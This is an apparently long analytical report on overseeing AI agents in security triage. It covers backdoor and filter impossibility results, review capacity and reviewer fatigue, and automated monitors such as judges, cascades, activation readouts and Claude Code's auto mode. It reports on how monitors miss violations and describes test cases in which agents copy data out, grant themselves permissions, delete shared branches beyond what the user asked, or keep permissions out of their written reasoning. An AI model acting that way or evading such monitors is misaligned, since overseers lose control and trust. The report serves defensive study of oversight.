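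For photographs, such a radius at least measures something relevant, because a picture with slightly altered colours still shows the same thing. Logs and code are different, because adding 0.3 to a user name has no meaning, and changing one character can make a harmless command destructive. Yet a programmer can rename every variable in a file without changing what the program does. Renaming was one of the edits that misled GPT-4 in the experiment by Ullah and colleagues.

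The method also fits yes-or-no features poorly. If the detector records "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, changing one feature moves the input a distance of 1, which is outside the radius of 0.64. Changing all 50 features from the earlier example moves it by √50, or about 7.1. A tester can enlarge the radius by using stronger noise, but too much noise obscures the features, and the network can no longer distinguish malware from harmless programs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that the usual kind of noise certifies only a region that extends equally far in every direction. Researchers have developed other kinds of noise for regions of other shapes, and some have also proved limits on what smoothing can do.

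### Adversarial training

Suppliers can also try to make the network more robust through adversarial training, one of Taddeo and colleagues' three requirements. For neural networks, a program usually searches for a small change to each training example that makes the network give a wrong answer, and the developer then trains the network on the changed example. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with ten search steps per example, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. This is an estimate based on how the method works, and developers know shortcuts that reduce the computation needed.

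Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a related method, certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. An image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels (out of 255) was right on 83.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures, while the same type of network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels was right on 57.2 per cent. The loss may well be smaller for malware, but even a small loss would add to a detector's false positives and false negatives.

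Adversarial training also leaves gaps in the region it is meant to protect. For two sentence classifiers in the contest, developers had used adversarial training on the same regions that the verification programs later examined. One classifier recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. Each has only 128 nodes in its hidden layer. Even so, the two best programs found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 regions, or 61 per cent, and proved the other 418 safe.

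These counterexamples are lists of numbers, and not all of them correspond to a sentence that somebody could write. The developers had encoded several rewordings of each sentence as points in a 30-dimensional space and drawn the smallest box that contained them all, which probably includes many points that match no sentence. The 61 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed, but it does show that a network can still have many weak points after adversarial training that its developers' attack search failed to remove.

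A network that resists small numerical changes may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. For example, a triage agent might follow instructions that an intruder has planted in a log, and training against slightly altered numbers does nothing to prevent this.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Better methods will probably narrow some of these gaps, but theoretical results suggest some will remain. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can give some models backdoors that no efficient test can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under similar assumptions, that no efficient filter can reliably stop every harmful input to a language model, or every harmful output.

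"Efficient" here means that the computing time does not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger. The cryptographic assumptions are that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. Most of the encryption on the internet depends on assumptions of this kind, so they are hard to dismiss, although nobody has proved them.

The backdoor result weakens the case for certificates from outside auditors, because an auditor who inspects only the finished model cannot rule out every backdoor, even with a large budget. This gives some support to Taddeo and colleagues' demand for in-house development.

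Both results show that such cases can exist, but not how common they are. Many real attackers use cruder methods, so a test that finds only crude flaws is still worth running.

### What this means for oversight in operation

Supervising a system in use is a smaller task than testing it beforehand, because supervisors deal only with the inputs that arrive, while testers have to consider every input an attacker might send. In the hypothetical centre, that means 10,000 alerts a day instead of 2^50 variants. Supervisors may also have evidence that did not exist before release, such as a computer starting to send data to an unknown server an hour after the agent closed an alert about that computer.

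This is a good reason to keep some control after release, but the theorems do not show that human oversight works. They do not cover how carefully people read alerts or how often they notice a mistake. There is also no reason to think that people can get around the computational limits. If no efficient filter can recognise a harmful input, an analyst with five minutes to review it probably won't either. Researchers still have to measure whether reviewers catch the easier cases.

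Some controls work even if nobody recognises the attack. The automatic expiry that Ghanem wants for blocked addresses works whether the mistake came from a backdoor, a rounding error or a badly chosen rule. An organisation could also cap the number of computers the system may isolate in an hour. A simple program can enforce this cap without determining what triggered each attempt.

Verification can also help if a small network makes one well-defined decision. The supplier would have to repeat the proof after every retraining, because a proof holds only for one fixed set of weights.

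Caps and expiry dates limit the harm from a system's actions, but they do not help with a wrongly closed alert, which a person or another program still has to find.

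## How much human review is possible

A reviewer has to open an alert to find out whether it was wrongly closed. In the hypothetical security operations centre, each review takes five minutes, so reviewing all 10,000 daily alerts would take about 833 hours a day. That is a full eight-hour shift for about 104 people, who would be repeating the work the AI system was meant to take over.

Reviewers can also cost more than the system they check. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, and tokens for 20 to 25 per cent. The split may differ for a triage agent, which has to read long logs.

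### What a filter leaves for people to read

The centre could let the AI system sort the alerts and give people only the ones it flags. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of real attacks (its recall) and 1 per cent of harmless alerts (its false-positive rate). It then flags nine of the 10 real attacks and closes the other one, and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. People then read about 109 alerts, which takes nine hours instead of 833.

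Only nine of the 109 are real attacks, or about 8 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone:

P(attack | flag) = P(attack) × P(flag | attack) / [P(attack) × P(flag | attack) + P(harmless) × P(flag | harmless)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the precision, the probability that a flagged alert is a real attack. With a base rate, P(attack), of 0.001, the precision is 0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01), or 0.083.

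The argument that a low base rate limits intrusion detection comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off. He knew of no experiments in computer security on how people respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

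The hypothetical filter is well past that point, since 92 per cent of its warnings are false. Catching all 10 attacks would raise its precision only to 9 per cent. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise precision to 47 per cent and cut the reading time to about an hour and a half, but a filter that achieves this by flagging only obvious cases will miss more attacks.

Real centres may do worse. At the one that Yang and colleagues measured, true attacks were ten times rarer than assumed here. With the same filter, fewer than one flagged alert in a hundred would be real, and reading the flagged alerts would take between 20 and 113 hours a day. The assumed recall of 90 per cent is also optimistic, since Tsegai and colleagues measured about 60 per cent. At that recall, the centre would miss four attacks a day.

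Large security companies face the same problem. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the company's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, and its staff send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. This ratio shows how much sorting has to happen before a person reads anything. It isn't a base rate of attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks were among the dropped leads.

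### Auditing the closed alerts

The tenth attack is among the 9,891 alerts that the system closed. If staff open 300 of them at random, they have about a 3 per cent chance of picking the right one. This audit takes 25 hours, almost three times as long as reading all the flagged alerts. For an even chance, they would have to open half of the closed alerts, which would take 412 hours, and they could still fail to recognise the attack.

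An audit that finds no attacks is weak evidence too. If a random sample of 300 alerts the system closed contains no attack, staff can be about 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than 1 per cent of all the alerts it closed. But 1 per cent would be almost 100 attacks, ten times as many as the centre receives in a day.

Random audits, like spot checks with a clone, are much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If a faulty update made the system wrongly close 5 per cent of alerts, a random sample of 300 alerts would include about 15 that were wrongly closed.

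Staff can look for rare errors by opening some kinds of closed alert more often than others (risk-weighted sampling). Suppose the system gives each alert a suspicion score, and half of the attacks it misses are among the 1,000 closed alerts with the highest scores. If staff open 300 alerts picked at random from that group, they have a 15 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.3) of finding a given missed attack, five times the chance if they picked the same number at random from all closed alerts.

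This depends on the scores being related to the system's mistakes. If they aren't, the chance stays at about 3 per cent. An attack disguised as the backup software gets a low score, so staff who open only high-scoring alerts will never see it. If staff took 200 alerts from the top 1,000 and 100 from the rest, their overall chance would be about 11 per cent, and an attack with a low score would still have a 1 per cent chance of being opened. It also helps to weight alerts by something an intruder can't easily change, such as how much customer data the affected computer holds.

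Some evidence suggests that choosing what to review matters in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which escalating selected cases to people gave about 15 per cent better recall than blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Perhaps the second system gave better signs of which cases were doubtful. At 10,000 alerts a day, a difference of that size would mean reviewing 960 more alerts, which would take 80 hours at five minutes each.

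### How fast intruders move

Review also has to finish in time to be useful. The best-known figures on intruders' speed come from security companies, which sell faster detection and response and so benefit when intruders seem fast.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their point of entry to other machines, a measure known as "breakout time". The fastest case took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, says that in the fastest cases intruders went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes, a quarter of the time needed a year earlier. The two companies' fastest cases differ, but SANS, which trains security staff, cautions that such statistics depend on each organisation's own view of the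 field.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response company Mandiant, reports on break-ins where one criminal group gets in and hands over access to another. The median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. This is the time to the hand-off, not to any theft, and only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

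Even so, approval before action can come too late. With 29 minutes available, a five-minute review finishes in time only if it starts within 24 minutes. If a theft begins after four minutes, it is under way before the review ends, even if the reviewer starts at once. For attacks that fast, the system has to act first, and people can only reverse the action later.

Other intruders are slow, which gives audits more time to find them. Kutscher also reports that the median time before anyone noticed an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, and that for espionage it was 122 days. Suppose an intruder sets off one alert a day, the system wrongly closes all of them, and staff open 300 random closed alerts daily. The chance that they open at least one of the intruder's alerts is about 35 per cent after 14 days and 98 per cent after 122. If reviewers recognise the attack when they see it, this audit is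 quite good at catching long intrusions, though it is nearly useless against an intruder who sets off only one alert.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

How long a request waits depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

- W is the average time a request waits before a reviewer starts on it.
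- ρ is the load, the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work takes up.
- c measures how much review times vary. It is their standard deviation divided by their average.
- s is the average review time.

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 when the load ρ is 50 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent or more, work arrives at least as fast as people can do it, and the queue grows without limit.

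The table applies this to the hypothetical centre, with one reviewer on duty around the clock (several people working in shifts). It assumes that alerts arrive at random and that c is 1. Only the filter's false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | Flagged alerts a day | Reviewer's load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | 38% | 3 minutes |
| 2% | 209 | 73% | 13 minutes |
| 2.5% | 259 | 90% | 44 minutes |
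| 2.7% | 279 | 97% | 2.5 hours |
| 3% | 309 | 107% | Grows without limit |

A software update that makes ordinary computers look suspicious might raise the rate from 1 to 2.5 per cent. The average wait would then exceed CrowdStrike's average breakout time, even though the reviewer works as well as before and still has some idle time. If the centre had only one eight-hour shift, it could not review even 109 alerts, which take about nine hours.

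Waiting time also depends on how much reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on errors that get past a reviewer and later need long repairs. If the reviewer in the first row also has to spend eight hours on one such case every day, the load rises to 71 per cent, slightly less than in the second row. But the average wait rises to more than four and a half hours, because everything else queues behind the long job. The centre can avoid this by giving long investigations to different staff.

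In the same model, longer checking catches more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the one before and delays every other task in the queue. When the queue is long, a reviewer who wants to minimise total delay therefore lets more low- and medium-risk work through unread and spends less time on the rest. This is mathematically the efficient choice, even for a reviewer who is neither lazy nor tired.

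Bartolucci and Vivo also work out when AI relieves an overloaded team. The system has to handle a large enough share of the tasks, and review plus expected repairs has to take less time than doing the task by hand. If staff spend four minutes checking each closed alert, and one in a hundred needs a two-hour repair, each alert takes 5.2 minutes on average. In the hypothetical centre, that is longer than a person would take to triage the alert by hand.

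An organisation can protect its reviewers by limiting their hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week. Reviewers don't have to rush, but requests beyond the cap wait in a queue. By Little's law, the average wait is the backlog divided by the number of requests completed per day. A reviewer who completes 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift and has a backlog of 500 is about five days behind.

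### A model of tired reviewers

The queue formula treats the hundredth review of the day as no worse than the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. He simulated a guard, a program that decides which actions of a coding agent a person must approve. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates everything above a threshold. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many actions the reviewer has already handled:

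r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 50 per cent at the 50th and 20 per cent at the 65th, where it stays. The formula does not account for breaks.

Turan tested this on 125 actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. He deliberately weighted the set towards difficult cases. A dangerous action can get through if the guard gives it a low score and lets it run without review, or if the guard escalates it to a reviewer who is too tired to stop it. Lowering the escalation threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common.

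| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, a reviewer who handles all 125 actions has an average reliability of about 48 per cent. If the guard escalates only 64 per cent of the actions, the reviewer handles 80 and average reliability rises to about 64 per cent. This gain outweighs the loss from the dangerous actions that the guard now lets through without review.

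More review does harm in this model only because harmless actions come before dangerous ones and tire the reviewer. An extra review at the end of the day would do no harm, since even a tired reviewer stops one dangerous action in five. So if the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, escalating everything would no longer be worse. A triage team can often sort its queue this way, but a coding agent waiting for permission to continue usually can't be kept waiting until the riskier requests have arrived.

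The simulation also shows how an attacker might exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success. When it escalated 26 per cent, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance. These figures assume that the guard always escalates the malicious action, which is less likely when the threshold for escalation is higher.

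None of these percentages should guide a real security team, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to measurements of people. He says the results follow from that curve. A different curve would change the best escalation rate, and with no fatigue the effect would disappear. Turan credits earlier work for the idea of a reviewer who tires.

The labels are also shaky, because Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. To estimate how much reviewers disagree, he had a language model play three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. These differences may reflect the instructions given to the model more than how security staff would judge the actions. Measured error rates of real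 reviewers would have to replace both the curve and the simulated reviewers.

If something like the curve held, sharing the work among reviewers would help a great deal. One reviewer with a capacity of 25 who read all 109 flagged alerts in order of arrival would recognise about five of the nine attacks. Three reviewers who split the same alerts would recognise almost all nine in the same total hours.

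### How many agents one person can supervise

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail but not hundreds, so that the supervisor's main job becomes deciding which agents to look at. A rough upper limit follows from the queueing model in *SARC* (2026), a design for building human approval and other limits into AI agents:

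N < c × μ / λ

N is the number of agents, and c is now the number of supervisors. Each agent sends λ requests per hour, and each supervisor can handle μ requests per hour. A supervisor who needs five minutes per request can handle 12 an hour. If each agent sends two an hour, one supervisor can keep up with fewer than six agents.

The practical limit is lower, because waiting times rise long before the supervisor is fully occupied. The average wait is 5 minutes with three agents, 10 minutes with four, and 25 minutes with five. If two supervisors share the requests from ten agents, the average wait is about 11 minutes, instead of 25 when each looks after five.

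The formula counts only the requests that agents send. A supervisor who also has to watch for trouble that no agent reports can manage fewer agents. The result also depends heavily on how long checking takes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that oversight is hardest to scale up when a task is easy to do and hard to verify. Closing an alert is one such task. If it takes half an hour to confirm that an email is harmless, as in Microsoft's figure, a supervisor can handle two requests an hour and cannot keep up with even one of these agents.

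Many current systems need human intervention more often than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, which found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The hypothetical centre's system takes 200,000 steps a day. If a person intervened after every ten steps, there would be 20,000 interventions a day, which would take 333 hours at one minute each. Such close supervision may suit an agent that does a few valuable tasks, but it is unworkable for alert triage.

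*SARC* also requires a rule for when nobody responds in time. Each kind of request has a "reversibility window", the period in which people can still undo the action without growing costs. If the average wait for a response is longer than this window, the organisation has to add staff, send fewer requests or block the action. A request that runs out of time counts as refused. In the paper's example, a purchase of €50,000 or more goes ahead only if a manager approves it within ten minutes.

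Refusing an action by default when the review time runs out makes sense for purchases, since a refused order can usually be placed again. It is riskier for automatic security responses, where refusing to isolate a computer leaves the intruder connected to it. A security team would have to choose the default separately for each action. If staff can reverse an isolation in seconds, it may be better to isolate the computer when the time runs out and let a person undo it.

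### Losing the skill to review

All of these calculations assume that reviewers start each day equally able, but their ability may decline over months and years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

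People who hand over the demanding parts of a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence or doubt a conclusion. Experienced programmers are less familiar with code that an agent wrote and find even simple faults in it harder to fix. Newcomers may never learn these skills, which seems especially relevant to security operations centres, where junior analysts sort alerts before they move on to investigations. Careless approvals may also affect later models, because developers often train models on people's responses.

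This position paper takes much of its evidence from other settings. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from reading security logs. People lose skills they don't use, so security analysts plausibly would too, but nobody seems to have followed them for several years to see how much they forget, and the size of the effect is unknown.

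Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think before they approve, and displays that help supervisors catch up on what an agent has been doing. They want employers to rotate staff, train them to notice their own fatigue, and keep them practising the underlying work.

Some of these remedies make the deadline harder to meet. In the centre with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, adding a one-minute pause to each review raises the load from 73 to 87 per cent and the average wait from 13 to 40 minutes. Pauses therefore suit audits, where a delay does little harm, better than urgent approvals.

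Audits can also give analysts practice, if they judge the sampled alerts before seeing the AI system's verdict. But at a rate of one missed attack per 9,891 closed alerts, an audit of 300 a day would include a real attack only about once a month. The centre can make up for this by planting simulated attacks. Planting five a day would add 25 minutes of daily work and test its reviewers about 150 times a month, though only on kinds of attack that somebody already knows how to imitate.

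## What automated monitors cost and what they catch

An organisation can also reduce its reviewers' work by having software check the AI system first and pass on only the doubtful cases. The filter in the hypothetical centre sorts alerts, whereas this monitor checks what the agent does while investigating them, such as which files it opens and which commands it runs. As with the filter, false alarms give reviewers more to read, and reviewers never see the problems it misses.

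### Four kinds of monitor

Imagine that a triage agent proposes to upload a log file to an outside website.

A monitor with fixed rules compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns, such as any upload to an address not on an approved list. This takes almost no computing time, and the same command always gets the same answer. But the rules match a command's wording and not its purpose, so they will stop a legitimate upload to a new supplier and miss an upload in a form that no rule covers.

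Developers train a small classifier on past actions they have labeled as acceptable or not. They first turn the text of each action into numbers, for instance by counting words and making rare words count for more. Training then gives each word a weight based on how strongly it points to a violation. For a new action, the program adds up the weights of its words and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

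A second language model can act as a judge. It receives written instructions, the agent's recent steps and the proposed action, and writes a verdict. It can take into account that an analyst asked for this log to go to the supplier. Developers can also have it reason in writing before it answers, which takes longer. This design needs the most computation.

A readout uses the internal activity of the agent's own model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Developers record these lists just before the agent takes permitted and forbidden actions, then calculate the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. When the agent proposes to upload the log, the program computes that sum and compares it with a threshold. This adds very little computation because the agent's model has already produced the numbers.

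### Checks that hold up the action

A blocking check makes the agent wait for the monitor's verdict before it acts, much as approval before action makes it wait for a person. A parallel check runs while the agent continues working, as in live supervision, so it may raise an alarm only after the damage is done. A parallel check is enough for a log search, which changes nothing, but the agent should wait for a verdict before disabling the account that a payment system runs under.

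Delays from blocking checks add up because an agent takes many steps. In a 20-step investigation, a one-second check at each step adds 20 seconds, and a 30-second check adds ten minutes. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike describes, data theft began within four minutes.

### The price of a cascade

Developers can combine the two designs in a cascade, where a check that takes little compute runs on every step and passes only the uncertain steps to one that takes more. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured a cascade for coding agents. It first uses 847 text patterns from public collections of security rules to give each step a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.4 or lower, or 0.8 or higher, the cascade keeps the rules' verdict. It sends the steps in between to a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

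Every step passes through the rules, so every step costs whatever the rules cost. A share of the steps also goes to the judge and costs the judge's price on top. The average cost per step is therefore:

C = c_s + α × c_l

- c_s is the cost of running the rules on one step, which Felicia and colleagues treat as zero.
- c_l is the cost of one call to the judge, $0.0003.
- α is the share of steps that go to the judge. The rules settled 74.2 per cent of steps, so α is 25.8 per cent.

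The hypothetical centre's agent takes 200,000 steps a day. If the judge checks every step, monitoring costs 200,000 × $0.0003, or $60 a day. The cascade costs 25.8 per cent of that, about $15.

In the tests, α stayed between 25 and 27 per cent whether 1 per cent or 20 per cent of the runs contained a violation, so a wave of attacks would not raise the cost of monitoring much. That cost depends more on what ordinary work looks like, and a triage agent's log searches may look quite different from programming. Each call would also cost more when a step contains pages of logs.

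### What the cheaper monitor misses

Felicia and colleagues compared the monitors on 216 runs. In half, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by copying data out or giving itself extra permissions. In the other half, it does the same kind of task faithfully. Language models wrote all the runs from 127 patterns of real incidents, so the runs are tidier than real logs. Each monitor saw one step at a time, before the step took effect.

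The judge alone classified 95 per cent of the runs correctly, and the cascade 66 per cent. The two differed even more in timing. The early intervention rate is the share of detected violations where the first alarm comes at the first bad step or within the next three. Multiplying this rate by recall gives the share of all violations that get a timely alarm.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Violations with a timely alarm |
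|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 policy constraints | 24% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Judge on every step | 95% | 6% | 89% | 85% |
| Cascade of patterns and judge | 76% | 44% | 40% | 30% |

The cascade does badly because the patterns often give wrong verdicts with high confidence, and the steps they settle are never passed to the judge. On average, the patterns raised their first alarm five steps before anything had gone wrong. Raising the alarm at a random step would have done about as well, with an early intervention rate of 24 per cent. This measure doesn't credit alarms that come too early, although they can still prevent the harm if they halt the agent. But halting the agent on these patterns' alarms would also stop 78 per cent of harmless runs.

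Reviewing false alarms costs far more than running the judge. If these rates held for the centre's 10,000 investigations a day, the judge would flag about 560 harmless ones, which would take staff 47 hours to read at five minutes each. The cascade would flag about 4,440, which would take 370 hours. Using the cascade instead of the judge would save the centre $45 a day on computing but add 323 hours of staff time.

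A judge that costs more to run can therefore save money overall by leaving staff less to read. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, wrongly flagged only 0.9 per cent of harmless runs. It would cost the centre $80 a day and leave seven and a half hours of reading, though its recall was lower, at 88 per cent. However, price does not reliably indicate quality. Claude Opus 4 would cost $3,000 a day, but it had the same false-positive rate as GPT-4.1-mini and slightly lower recall.

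These figures are probably all best cases. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge had recall of only 62 per cent and a false-positive rate of 36 per cent, while the patterns' false-positive rate fell to 19 per cent. Felicia and colleagues say the harmless runs in this set came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made the runs unusually easy for the patterns and unusually hard for the judge. That may explain the false-positive rates, but it doesn't obviously explain the judge's lower recall. A security team would have to measure recall and false positives on its own agent's work before relying on either monitor.

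### A slow judge and a fast readout

Felicia and colleagues' judge took 0.2 to 0.9 seconds per call, depending on its instructions and how many earlier steps it read. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) measured a judge that took 33 seconds. This judge, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, read the agent's history and written reasoning, then reasoned at length itself. Even with shortcuts that avoid rereading text, it used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn.

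The readout took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor. If the program first has to rerun the agent's text through the model to get the internal numbers, the whole check takes 32 to 97 milliseconds, which is still hundreds of times faster than the judge.

The two judges differ so much mainly because of how much they write. The one in *StepShield* returns a short verdict, while the other writes about 1,800 tokens on average before each verdict. The papers also use different measures. Felicia and colleagues use OpenAI's price for a small model, which does not show how the judge's computation compares with the agent's. Fayyazi and colleagues count the judge's calculations as a multiple of the agent's. That multiple is highest, at 64, for an agent that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, because the judge's computation hardly changes from one agent to another.

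The gap is smaller in money than in time. Each check took 33 seconds when the processor handled one at a time, but used only 3.2 seconds of processor time when it handled 24 together. At that rate, checking 200,000 steps a day would take about 176 processor-hours, or seven to eight processors running around the clock. Assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour, this would cost roughly $350 a day, about six times as much as the judge in *StepShield*.

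Running the slow judge in parallel only partly solves the problem of delay. One agent took 5.8 seconds per turn, so it would have taken about five more steps before the verdict arrived, which is outside the three-step window in *StepShield*. Another took 30 seconds per turn and would have taken only one more step.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested accuracy on tasks that come in two versions, where a single fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a support ticket, decides whether an action is allowed. The probability that the readout gave a forbidden action a higher value than an acceptable one was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At the chosen threshold, the readout flagged 84 to 98 per cent of violations and 7 to 14 per cent of allowed critical actions.

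Monitors that only read text did about as well. The slow judge also scored 0.94, and a small word-based classifier scored 0.93, so the readout's advantage at this point is its speed. When the agents were under pressure to keep permissions out of their written reasoning, the judge flagged 96 per cent of violations and the readout 85 per cent. The classifier's score is perhaps the most useful for a small security team, because the program is cheap and needs no access to the agent's model. But its developers trained it on the same kinds of task, and it might do worse on unfamiliar work.

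A readout needs access to the model's internal numbers. An organisation has that access if it runs an open model on its own machines, but usually not if it rents a model over the internet. Microsoft's customers presumably could not build a readout for the triage agent in Defender, so Microsoft would have to build it.

A monitor also needs to keep checking after it catches one bad step. When the system rewrote only one flagged turn by Google's Gemma-4, 70 per cent of the violations prevented at that turn happened later in the same run. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore had the system check every action. On the first flag, it adjusted the model's internal activity and had the model write the turn again. On later flags, it asked for approval. Among runs where the action was forbidden, the share in which Gemma-4 committed a violation fell from 70 to 9 per cent, and the model still completed its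 authorised work. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78 to 60 per cent.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic uses a cascade in Claude Code, its programming agent. In "auto mode", an automated check replaces a person's approval of each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

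Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the monitor checks. Actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching text, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Nearly everything else, including system commands and web requests, goes to a language model that acts as judge. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans the files and pages before the agent reads them.

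The judge first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers that the action should be blocked, it then reasons about the action before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first step alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the second step reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the second step raised the share the judge let through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate with both steps could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

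In *StepShield* the lightweight check could either clear or flag a step, whereas the quick answer here can only clear an action. This restriction prevents the flood of false alarms. The same formula for average computation applies, with an α of about 8.5 per cent on ordinary work. If reasoning took ten times as much computation as a quick answer, an average check would take as much as 1 + 0.085 × 10, or 1.85, quick answers, compared with 10 if the judge reasoned about every action.

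The judge's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block. These include destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security by switching off logs, searching for passwords the agent was not given, and putting changes into a live product without review. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

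A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval, or stops if nobody is available. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would get 20 mistaken blocks only after about 5,000 checked actions. A short session that reaches the limit has probably run into a real problem, unless one harmless task keeps triggering the same mistake.

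Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor by inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them. Anthropic then gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. Both figures include attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks that it had held back. Among the held-back attacks, the revised judge caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught.

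Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses. Ordinary cases are not necessarily easier, though, since the miss rate on real actions was 17 per cent. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when auto mode was off, so the test provides little evidence of what the monitor adds.

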